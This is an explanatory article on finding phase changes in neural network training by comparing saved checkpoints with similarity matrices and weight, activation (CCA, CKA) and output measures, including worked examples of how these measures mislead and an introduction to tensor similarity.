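# Detecting phase changes in neural network training by comparing checkpoints

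## Checkpoints, phase changes and similarity matrices

A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine which function. Training starts with random weights. At each step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes an error score called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After thousands of steps or more, the network computes a useful function.

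During most training runs, engineers save the network's weights at intervals, partly in case of a crash. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete network, so researchers can run it, examine its parts or compare it with another checkpoint long after training has ended. Comparing checkpoints in pairs is one way to find out when a network acquired some ability or habit, and whether it did so gradually or within a short stretch of training. If the checkpoints before step 5,000 all resemble each other, the later ones all resemble each other, and the two groups differ, then something probably happened near step 5,000. The strength of that inference depends on how resemblance is measured and how far apart the checkpoints are.

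### What loss and accuracy curves leave out

Researchers usually follow a training run by plotting the loss or accuracy against the training step, with one curve for the training data and another for validation data, which they hold back from training. As ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* points out, these curves are coarse. A bump in a language model's training loss may come from a batch of gibberish or from the model developing a basic new capability, and the curve looks much the same either way.

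Averaging can also hide abrupt changes in individual skills. If a network learns a hundred skills abruptly but at different times, the loss on each skill falls sharply while the average loss falls smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such hidden changes in a small language model that learned to add three-digit numbers. They recorded the loss on each of 5,000 output digits every 20 training steps and grouped digits with similar loss curves. The groups matched the digit's position in the sum but not whether it required a carry. Even in the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the digits required one. When they split each curve into the parts due to movement along particular directions in weight space and grouped again, the highest share rose to 97%. About 36% of the new groups had their sharpest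 change after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened out, while none of the groups built from the original loss curves did.

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) note in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* that performance measures also miss a switch from one algorithm to another that does equally well. Conversely, they warn that an all-or-nothing metric can show a sudden jump when a model is improving gradually. For example, a model might have to get five digits right to score a point. If its accuracy per digit climbs steadily from 50% to 95%, and errors on different digits are independent, its score rises from 3% to 77%, with most of the rise near the end.

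Work on checkpoints repeatedly discusses grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. In the standard example, modular addition, the network soon gets the training sums right, fails on held-out sums for many more passes through the data, and then rather suddenly gets those right as well.

A backdoor is a learned response to a particular trigger in the input that leaves behaviour on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. Measuring accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore does little or nothing to reveal it. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) found this when they trained a backdoor into an image classifier.

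### What counts as a phase change

Researchers mostly call phase changes in training "phase transitions", and they use the term in several senses. Arnold and colleagues use it for a sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour as a control parameter varies. The parameter can be the training step, a number in the prompt, or the temperature setting that governs how randomly a model picks its words. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, define a phase transition by the loss curve, as a period containing an inflection in the loss that then lasts, with no return to chance performance. This definition is easy to apply to grokking but of little use for a backdoor, or for a carry skill hidden by averaging, because it excludes any change that doesn't show up in the chosen loss.

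Physicists define a phase transition more strictly. As Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, a true phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system, where some quantity stops being a smooth function of the control parameter. In any finite system the change is rounded off. A rapid change that would stay smooth even in the infinite limit is a "crossover", not a phase transition. They analysed a one-layer network that learns to copy the previous word of a sequence, with the amount of training data as the control parameter. With the standard form of attention (the mechanism by which such networks combine information from different positions), the network learns to copy through a true transition. With a simplified linear form, it learns through a crossover, which can still look sharp in a finite experiment and bring a visible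 drop in loss, so these signs alone don't establish a phase transition.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, object on these grounds to calling a steep curve from a network of one size a phase transition, and they ran the kind of test that the strict sense requires. They used the modulus of the addition task as the system's size, varied the fraction of all sums used for training, and repeated every condition with 50 random starts. As the modulus grew, the change in the network's internal geometry became sharper around a shared boundary at roughly 40% of the sums, and the statistics strongly disfavoured a simple smooth crossover. The study did not settle whether the transition is continuous or abrupt in the physicist's sense. Because the measurements come from the end of training, they are good evidence about how the finished network depends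 on its data, but not about how quickly a single network changes during a run.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites a caution from Bahri and colleagues that deep learning operates far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor for a qualitative change of regime.

The strict sense cannot be applied when comparing checkpoints from one run, because a run has only one size. Here, a phase change means a change in what a network computes that is fast compared with the changes before and after it. This is close to the definition of Arnold and colleagues, with the training step as the control parameter and the surrounding rate of change as the standard for "sudden". A phase change need not appear in the loss. Identifying one requires evidence of how fast the network was changing before and after, which a comparison of just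 two checkpoints, one from each side, does not provide.

### Reading a similarity matrix

The similarity matrix for K checkpoints, ordered by time, is a K × K table whose entry (i, j) is the similarity of checkpoints i and j. Papers usually print it as a grid of coloured cells. Common similarity measures give 1 for a network compared with itself, so the diagonal from top left to bottom right is uniformly bright and carries no information. The matrix is symmetric, so one half of it is enough.

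If the similarity scores fall evenly with distance from the diagonal, the network is changing gradually, with each checkpoint slightly different from the last. A phase change appears as two bright blocks on the diagonal that meet at a corner, with dim rectangles on either side of the diagonal. The score drops whenever two checkpoints fall on opposite sides of the change, even if they are close together. A bright rectangle far from the diagonal indicates a return to an earlier state, as when a network relearns something it had forgotten.

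Such a return can also be an artifact of the measure. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, tracked two geometric properties of the activations inside Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with published checkpoints. The deep layers of the untrained network fell in the same region as those of the trained one when compared by these two properties. Only a third quantity, which describes how the activations move from layer to layer, distinguished them.

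A dim stripe, one row and the matching column, means that a single checkpoint is unlike all the others, so its edge is not a boundary between phases. Arnold and colleagues found such outliers in Pythia models, with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart ("epochs" in their wording). On very short prompts, the models' outputs changed drastically near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, then almost immediately returned to what they had been. Comparing the checkpoints on either side of each outlier confirmed the return, so none of the three marks a change from one lasting regime to another.

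### The block contrast, and a drift that passes for a jump

To put a number on a block pattern, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues subtract the average similarity across a boundary from the average similarity within the blocks on either side of it:

Δ = (mean similarity within the two groups) − (mean similarity between the groups)

A high block contrast, Δ, means that the two groups are sharply split. A small calculation shows that Δ can be high even if the network did not jump from one group to the other.

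Suppose a network drifts at a constant rate, so that the similarity of its checkpoints at times s and t is exp(−|s − t|/10). Checkpoints one unit apart have similarity 0.90, and checkpoints ten units apart have similarity 0.37. Suppose also that six checkpoints are saved, at times 0 through 5, and split into the first three and the last three. Excluding the diagonal, the mean similarity is 0.876 within the groups and 0.746 between them, so the difference Δ is about 0.13. Δ is positive even though there is no phase change, because checkpoints in the same group are closer in time on average.

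Now save the same network at times 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| **1** | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| **2** | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| **10** | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| **11** | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| **12** | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

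The mean within the groups is still 0.876, but the mean between them falls to 0.370 and Δ rises to about 0.51. The break between the groups is a gap in the record, but anyone who saw this table without the time labels would report two distinct regimes. So neither a positive Δ nor a visible block proves a phase change by itself.

There is also no threshold above which Δ reliably indicates a phase change. Twenty evenly spaced checkpoints of the same drifting network, at times 0 to 19, give a Δ of about 0.31, compared with 0.13 for six checkpoints, only because the groups cover more time. Including the diagonal also raises Δ, from 0.13 to 0.17 in the six-checkpoint case. An analyst who chooses the split after looking at the matrix will tend to pick the one that gives the largest Δ.

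A sliding comparison is more informative. Arnold and colleagues move a candidate boundary along an evenly spaced series, compare equal numbers of points on each side, and look for local peaks in the difference. Applying this method to Δ with three checkpoints on either side gives 0.13 at every position, because the drift is constant. A phase change would appear as a peak above that level.

Evenly spaced checkpoints can still mislead, because networks seldom change at a constant rate. Arnold and colleagues found that Pythia changed fastest at the very start of training, and that differences between neighbouring checkpoints later shrank towards zero. Suppose similarity depends only on the ratio of the two steps, so that steps 1,000 and 2,000 score 0.5 and steps 9,000 and 10,000 score 0.9. With evenly spaced checkpoints, the matrix shows a large bright block late in training, even though the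 network slows down smoothly. Checkpoints at doubling intervals (1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on) remove the block, because every neighbouring pair then scores 0.5.

Logarithmic spacing is common for that reason. Song and colleagues used 19 roughly log-spaced checkpoints, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used 101 for their language model. But this spacing creates a block in the matrix even when the network drifts at a constant rate. With the exponential similarity above, checkpoints at times 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 have neighbour scores of 0.90, 0.82, 0.67, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.04, so the early checkpoints form a bright block in one corner while the late ones have little similarity to any other checkpoint.

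### Controls

The most direct check is to train a control without the suspected cause, either as a second run or as a further stretch of the same run. If new data is the suspected cause of the boundary, the control continues on the old data with the same learning-rate schedule and saves checkpoints at the same times. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues included such a stage in one experiment to separate the effect of restarting the learning rate from that of changing the data. The control's Δ is the baseline. In the drifting example, the control's Δ would also be 0.51, so the original run would show no excess over the baseline.

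Repeating a run with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, shows whether a boundary is specific to that run. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) reports a case where timing barely varied: a ratio tracked during training began to collapse at about step 7,500, give or take 300, in all four seeds. But among 40 runs on modular addition, Hu and colleagues found some that converged thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) before others. When timing varies this much, it makes more sense to check whether the boundary accompanies the same event in each run, such as the fall in validation loss, than whether it comes at the same step. Repeating runs with different seeds doesn't correct for badly spaced checkpoints. If every run saves at times 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, every run will show the same false break between times 2 and 10.

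Adding checkpoints around an apparent boundary helps distinguish a real jump from steady drift. In the drifting example, adding checkpoints at times 3 to 9 turns the sharp edge into an even fade, whereas a real jump would stay confined to one short interval. Song and colleagues report that the share of deep-layer states in the region typical of trained models rises from almost zero to the vast majority between steps 256 and 512. These are neighbouring checkpoints in their series, so their data cannot show whether the rise took ten steps or two hundred. Saving checkpoints often is easy for small networks, but Kangaslahti and colleagues, who measured theirs every 20 steps, expect that larger models may require wider spacing and give a weaker signal. If nobody saved the intermediate weights, researchers have to resume training from the last checkpoint before the boundary, with the same data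 in the same order, and save more often.

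## Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Researchers score a pair of checkpoints by comparing the networks' weights, the activations of their inner layers (the numbers that the neurons produce on a given input) or their outputs. The choice matters because two networks can score near 0 on one measure and perfectly on another, even when both are calculated correctly.

### Weights

To compare weights, write all the weights of each network as one long vector, θ. The weight cosine of two networks is

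cos(θ₁, θ₂) = (θ₁ · θ₂) / (‖θ₁‖ ‖θ₂‖)

where θ₁ · θ₂ is the sum of the products of corresponding weights and ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The Euclidean distance, ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, is the length of the straight line between them. Both measures are cheap and need no data, but they only work for networks with the same architecture.

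Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give different results for the same run. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) observes that the weights of image classifiers grow outward from the origin during training because of the usual loss function. This growth increases the Euclidean distance between checkpoints but does not change their cosine similarity. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 50 similarity measures, points out that cosine similarity changes slowly at small angles, so even a score of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18°.

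A more serious problem is that many different settings of the weights give the same function. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) describes several of these weight-space symmetries. A hidden neuron corresponds to a row of one weight matrix and a column of the next, so reordering the rows and columns together changes the weights but not the function. Even a layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million possible orders. Scaling up a layer's activations and compensating in the next layer also leaves the function unchanged. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, so infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same scores. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes weight space as partitioned into classes, each containing all the settings that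 give one function. Weight cosine and Euclidean distance treat members of the same class as different networks.

A single unit of a bilinear layer, a kind of layer that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use in their experiments, is small enough to check by hand. The unit computes two weighted sums of its input, multiplies them together and scales the product:

output = D × (L · x) × (R · x)

With L = (1, 0), R = (0, 1) and D = 1, the output is x₁x₂. Swapping L and R gives x₂x₁, which is the same function, but changes the flattened weights from (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 0, 1). These two vectors have a dot product of 1 and each has length √3, so their cosine similarity is 1/3.

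Changing D from 1 to −1 while keeping the original L and R makes the output −x₁x₂, the negative of the original function. The flattened weights become (1, 0, 0, 1, −1), and their dot product with the original weights is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the cosine is again 1/3. The cosine is therefore the same whether the function is unchanged or negated.

### Neuron matching and loss barriers

Researchers can undo a reordering of neurons before they compare weights. In the method that Klabunde and colleagues call correlation match, they run both networks on the same inputs and calculate how strongly each neuron in one network correlates with each neuron in the other. They then pair the neurons up, and the average correlation of the pairs,

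(1/p) Σⱼ corr(neuron j, its partner),

where p is the number of neurons, is itself a similarity score. Reordering the second network's weights to follow the pairing also makes the weight cosine more meaningful.

Matching has two drawbacks. It brings back the need for data, because the pairing depends on which inputs the networks run on. It also corrects only for the order of the hidden neurons, not for other symmetries. The bilinear unit above has a single hidden neuron, so there is nothing to reorder, and the cosine between the original and swapped versions stays at 1/3. Tensor similarity is meant to remove the swap symmetry along with the others.

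A loss barrier provides a different kind of comparison. Take the straight line between two networks in weight space,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, for α between 0 and 1,

and measure the loss at points along it. The barrier is the amount by which the highest loss on the line exceeds the loss at the worse of the two ends. (Some definitions subtract the average of the two ends.) If there is no barrier, the two networks lie in one region of low loss, at least along that line.

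Two sets of weights can compute the same function and still have a large barrier between them, as the swapped unit shows. Halfway between its two versions, L and R are both (½, ½), and the unit computes (x₁ + x₂)²/4. Suppose the task is to output x₁x₂ and the inputs are independent standard normal draws. The mean squared error is then 0 at both ends and 0.75 in the middle, not much better than the error of 1 from always outputting zero. Because of such barriers, people who interpolate between two models typically align their weights first, according to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*.

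Two checkpoints can also behave differently with no loss barrier between them. Fort and colleagues review work by Goodfellow and Vinyals, who found that the loss falls steadily along the straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights, even though only the trained network can do the task. For networks trained from different starting weights, the straight line does cross a region of high loss, but curved paths of low loss connect every pair that researchers had tried. Along those paths the loss hardly changes while the function changes a lot. A loss barrier therefore gives information about the shape of the loss around two networks, but is only weak evidence about whether they compute the same thing.

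### When comparing weights does work

Weights are easier to compare when the checkpoints come from the same run. As Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note, a training update doesn't arbitrarily reshuffle the weights, so neuron 7 at step 1,000 normally corresponds to neuron 7 at step 2,000.

Schürholt and Borth (2020), in *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress*, tested how much can be recovered from weights alone. They trained two small architectures, one convolutional and one fully connected, to recognise handwritten digits. They ran each architecture 250 times, changing only the random seed, and saved the weights after every epoch. Grouping the checkpoints by Euclidean distance sorted all of them into the correct runs. The distances were less reliable for ordering checkpoints within a run, giving the right order for 69% of the steps from one epoch to the next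 in the convolutional networks and only 36% in the fully connected networks.

The paper offers two explanations for the lower figure. The fully connected networks may not have converged, or their weights may have kept moving in a noise-like way that no longer affected their behaviour. If the second explanation is right, a matrix of weight similarities would show steady change late in training even though the function had stopped changing. A low weight cosine between two checkpoints of one run shows that the weights have moved, but not how much of that movement affected the network's behaviour.

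### Activations

Representation-based measures compare two networks on the same n inputs. Running the inputs through a layer with p neurons in the first network gives an n × p table of activations, X, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The second network gives a table Y in the same way. In both tables, subtracting each column's average from its entries removes any constant shift.

Comparing the activations X and Y entry by entry would fail, as it does for weights, because the order of neurons is arbitrary. One network may also spread a piece of information over many neurons while another stores it in one. So researchers look for a measure that gives the same score despite such differences. They disagree mostly about which differences should leave the score unchanged.

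Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the neurons in X and the weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the mean of these correlations. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) added a step before CCA to remove noise. This step reduces each layer to its principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and keeps enough of them to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. In an early use of SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues studied training and found that layers settle into their final form in order, starting with those nearest the input.

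Plain CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map of the activations, meaning any reversible mixing and stretching of the neurons. A reasonable argument for this is that the next layer could undo the map in its own weights, leaving the network's behavior unchanged. SVCCA has the same property only if the map leaves the retained components the same, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, although Raghu and colleagues describe it as having the property in general. Stretching a low-variance direction can bring it into the retained set, which changes the score.

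Kornblith and colleagues also object to the invariance itself. They prove that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any measure with full invariance to invertible linear maps gives the same result for every representation of full rank. This happens because if the n rows of X are linearly independent, some invertible map turns them into any other n independent rows, so the measure has to treat the two sets as equivalent. With 500 images and a layer of 1,000 neurons, CCA will typically give a perfect score even if one of the tables contains random numbers.

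More inputs would fix that problem, but Kornblith and colleagues make two other arguments that don't depend on the number of inputs. Training is sensitive to stretching, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar large principal components, which suggests that the scale of a direction carries information. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales activations. This rescaling amounts to an invertible linear map, yet it changes how the network behaves, so it isn't clear that a measure should ignore it.

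### What CKA measures

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares inputs with each other before it compares networks. For each network, the table XXᵀ contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, so it records which inputs the layer treats as alike. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two networks' tables, once centred, an interpretation that *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) spells out. With centred activations it is equal to

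CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations changes no dot product between inputs, and reordering neurons is a special case of a rotation or reflection, so neither affects CKA. Multiplying all activations by one number cancels out of the formula. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score.

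Orthogonal Procrustes, another measure with similar aims, rotates or reflects one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance. The table shows which changes leave each score the same, for the standard versions that Klabunde and colleagues describe.

| Change to the activations | Mean CCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA | Orthogonal Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
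| Reordering neurons | same | same | same | same |
| Rotation or reflection | same | same | same | same |
| Multiplying everything by one number | same | same | same | changes |
| Adding a constant to each neuron | same | same | same | changes |
| Any invertible linear map | same | changes | changes | changes |

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether similarity measures could match corresponding layers in two networks of the same design with different starting weights. Layer 5 of one network, for example, should resemble layer 5 of the other more than it resembles any other layer. CKA reliably identified the corresponding layers, but the CCA-based measures did not.

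### Where CKA misleads

Because CKA squares the variance of each direction, a few high-variance directions can largely determine the score. Suppose a layer has eleven uncorrelated directions, one with a standard deviation of 10 and ten with a standard deviation of 1. A second layer shares the large direction, but its ten small ones are unrelated to the first layer's. The numerator of CKA is then proportional to 100² = 10,000 and the denominator to 100² + 10 = 10,010, so CKA is 0.999, while the mean canonical correlation is only 1/11, or 0.09. A network could therefore completely reorganise the ten small directions between two checkpoints, and CKA would still rate the checkpoints as nearly identical.

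Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the representations of a language model and an image classifier. The CKA similarity between the original and altered representations was still high after accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent.

CKA can also be far too low. Davari and colleagues took two identical representations and moved the activations of a single input in one of them. This brought CKA almost to zero without making the classes any harder to separate. With 1,000 inputs and 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, moving one input very far away makes it dominate the altered representation's table of dot products, and CKA with the original falls to about √100/1,000, or 0.01. They also altered several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with hardly any effect on the model's outputs. When comparing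 checkpoints, a single unusual input whose activations become very large partway through training could therefore create a dark band or a block boundary by itself.

The choice of inputs causes other errors, and Klabunde and colleagues collect several of them. If two images are similar, the early layers of almost any network will represent them similarly, so part of the similarity score comes from the data. Cui and colleagues found that two random, untrained networks could score higher than two networks trained for the same task. Features that occur together also inflate scores. If one network recognises faces by the hair and another by the eyes, ordinary photographs won't separate them, because most faces have both. Jones and colleagues found that similarity dropped sharply on synthetic images that broke up such combinations. The usual estimate of CKA is also too high when there are fewer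 inputs than neurons, so researchers need to use a corrected version.

Schürholt and Borth report that a model's similarity to its earlier self, measured by SVCCA or CKA, fell quickly during fine-tuning. These measures also could not always distinguish between different models run on the same data.

### Outputs

There is less room for disagreement about whether two networks' outputs match than about whether their weights or activations do, because each output has a fixed meaning. If the third output is the probability of "cat" in one network, it is also the probability of "cat" in the other. A classifier outputs a score or probability for each class, and a language model usually outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

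Disagreement is the fraction of inputs on which the two networks give different top answers:

disagreement = (number of inputs with different predicted classes) / n

The fraction of inputs on which two checkpoints disagree is easy to interpret, but its possible range depends on their accuracy. Two networks can only disagree on an input if at least one of them is wrong, so two checkpoints with 99% accuracy disagree on at most 2% of inputs. If accuracy rises during training, disagreement between neighbouring checkpoints tends to fall for that reason alone. Klabunde and colleagues list several corrections, such as dividing by one network's error rate or rescaling the score relative to the minimum and maximum that the two error rates allow.

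The cosine of outputs is computed the same way as the cosine of weights, after flattening each network's outputs on the shared inputs into one vector. It uses every output instead of only the largest, and it ignores overall scale. If the outputs are probabilities, no entry is negative, so the cosine cannot fall below 0 and is often high even when the predictions are quite different.

Total variation distance compares probabilities directly. For two distributions p and q over the same classes, it is

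TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

with the sum taken over the classes c. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p(c) log(p(c)/m(c))

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and always finite, and with base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1. Researchers average both it and the Kullback-Leibler divergence over the inputs. They can also use such distances to compare the two sides of a moving boundary, as Arnold and colleagues do.

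The following calculations, for one input and two classes, show how far the four can diverge:

| First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Disagreement | Cosine | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0 | 0.728 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1.00, 0.00 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.01 | 0.0050 |

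In the first row, a trivial change in probability counts as complete disagreement, while in the second, a large gain in confidence counts as no disagreement. The last two rows have the same total variation, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is more than 60 times larger when a probability rises from zero. The divergence is therefore more sensitive both to behavior a network has only just begun to show and to noise in very small probabilities.

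The distance between two networks also depends on how their predictions on many inputs are combined. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, treat a network's predictions on all inputs as one joint distribution, and they warn that some distances, such as the Hellinger distance, then saturate. The Hellinger distance depends on the overlap between two distributions, and the joint overlap is the product of the overlaps on single inputs. With an overlap of 0.99 on each of 1,000 inputs, the product is about 0.00004, so two nearly identical networks appear to be almost as far apart as possible. An overlap of 0.90 on each input gives practically the same distance. A similarity matrix built this way would be dark everywhere off the diagonal. Mao and colleagues instead use the Bhattacharyya distance, averaging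 −log(overlap) over the inputs, which gives 0.01 in the first case and 0.11 in the second.

Output comparisons can't detect a change if the test inputs don't exercise the part of the function that changed. A backdoor whose trigger appears in one test image out of 10,000 can add at most 0.0001 to the disagreement or the total variation, and if no test image contains the trigger, it adds nothing. Klabunde and colleagues describe a more common problem, which is that two models may agree because the test inputs are easy. Inputs unlike the training data tend to bring out larger differences. A good output score is evidence about the inputs tested, and extending it to other inputs requires a reason to think they are similar.

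### Equal outputs, different representations

Klabunde and colleagues explain why comparing activations and comparing outputs can lead to different conclusions. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks whose representations differ at one layer can still give the same outputs, because a later layer can compensate for the difference.

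If a layer has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, multiplying one neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same. Linear CKA between the original layer and the altered one is (1 + 100)/(√2 × √(1 + 10,000)), which is about 0.71. Someone who saw this value between two checkpoints might suspect a phase change, although the function had not changed.

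Checkpoints with high CKA can likewise differ in their outputs. If the activations of one checkpoint are a rotated copy of the other's, CKA is 1. But the next layer's weights correspond to particular directions in activation space, so the outputs will differ unless those weights rotate too.

For the same reason, measures that ignore the order of neurons are unsuitable for outputs. Unlike the order of hidden neurons, which is arbitrary, the order of output neurons determines what the network is predicting. Suppose one classifier puts 100% on "cat" for every cat and on "dog" for every dog, and another does the reverse. CKA gives the pair a perfect score because swapping the two columns turns one set of outputs into the other, even though they disagree on every input.

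### An early side-by-side comparison

Fort and colleagues measured both weight cosine and prediction disagreement between pairs of checkpoints from the same training run. They wanted to explain why averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks works so well. Their small convolutional network reached 64% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The checkpoints were largely similar by both measures.

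When networks were trained from different random starts, their final weight vectors were essentially at right angles, with a cosine near zero, and their predictions differed far more than those of checkpoints from a single run. A larger network with 90% accuracy gave the same pattern. The disagreement in predictions shows that the networks computed different functions. The near-zero cosine doesn't show this by itself, because two random vectors with a million entries typically have a cosine of around 0.001 in size. Independently trained networks would therefore probably score near zero even if they computed the same function with their neurons in a different order.

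Fort and colleagues also sampled networks near a trained one in weight space, using random steps and several standard sampling methods. The sampled networks' predictions stayed close to the original's. Together with the results across runs, this supports comparing weights as a rough guide within a run, but not between runs. The experiment doesn't settle whether either measure can detect a phase change, because it included no known change, such as a planted backdoor, to check them against.

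Mao and colleagues recorded the predictions of 2,296 training configurations on CIFAR-10, about 150,000 checkpoints in all. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances between them, and different random starts had little effect on the path. This seems to conflict with the finding that separate runs reach different functions, but the choice of inputs probably explains part of the difference. Mao and colleagues mapped predictions on the training images, which most of the networks eventually classified almost perfectly, while Fort and colleagues used validation images, where there are many more ways to be wrong. Two networks can also follow similar paths overall and still differ on many individual images.

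### Do representation scores track function?

Because outputs have a clear meaning, researchers can use them to test representation-based measures such as CKA. If changing a network's behavior lowers its CKA with the original network, and larger changes in behavior lower it more, then CKA tracks function at least in that setting.

Klabunde and colleagues review several such tests, and the measures' rankings depend on the test. Ding and colleagues varied random seeds, removed principal components and used unfamiliar inputs, and found that orthogonal Procrustes tracked changes in accuracy better than CKA did. Hayne and colleagues deleted neurons from image classifiers and found that Procrustes and CKA both did better than measures based on CCA. The later ReSi benchmark compared more than 20 measures on image, text and graph models, and none was consistently best. A measure that compares each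 input's nearest neighbours had the best average rank for tracking the Jensen-Shannon divergence between outputs, but its rank varied from 1 to 18 depending on the model and data.

CKA did worse in a newer test. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, studied 21 language models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They measured how similarly each model represents the same sentences in ten languages. Then they fine-tuned the models on tasks in English and tested them on the same tasks in other languages. If a score captures how much the languages share inside a model, models with high scores should transfer better.

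CKA had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with transfer. Its scores for all 21 models fell between 0.58 and 0.73, even though some models transferred far better than others. A measure that compares the activity of individual neurons across languages correlated at 0.84, and a neighbourhood measure, which counts how often a token's five nearest neighbours include tokens from other languages, correlated at 0.90. Only the neighbourhood measure's correlation remained statistically significant among models from the same family.

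Holmström and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to anisotropy, the tendency of activations to cluster in a narrow cone. In the layers they examined, two random activation vectors had an average cosine between 0.86 and 0.99. Most of the variance can then lie in a few directions while the differences of interest lie in the rest, much as in the eleven-direction example above. Their CKA scores compare languages within one model, so the result doesn't carry over directly to checkpoints. But anisotropy is common in language models, so it is reasonable to check for it before reading much into a high CKA between two checkpoints of one.

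They also tracked the neighbourhood measure through training. In one BLOOM model with 1.1 billion parameters, the score jumped somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000. That interval is too wide to show that the change was abrupt, although they call it an abrupt phase transition.

Other recent work tries to get representation scores without running the networks. Lin and colleagues trained a second network to predict CKA and several related scores from the weights and architecture of two models. It worked on models outside its training set, and its predictions helped choose where to connect the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. This could save a lot of computation for a long series of checkpoints. But the predictor learns from scores measured on a fixed set of inputs, so if CKA doesn't detect a change on those inputs, an accurate prediction of CKA won't either.

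## Tensor similarity: comparing functions through their weights

Tensor similarity measures how similar two networks' functions are without running either network on data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced it in May 2026. Like the weight cosine, it is a cosine, but it compares the polynomials that the weights define instead of the weights. It therefore works only for networks whose outputs are polynomials of their inputs, which excludes nearly all networks used in practice.

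Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want a similarity measure to meet three criteria. It should depend only on the networks, not on a sample of data, because a sample can miss a backdoor. It should stay the same under any change of weights that doesn't change the function, so it shouldn't depend on whether a mechanism is in one neuron or many, or in one layer or several. It should also take little compute for large networks.

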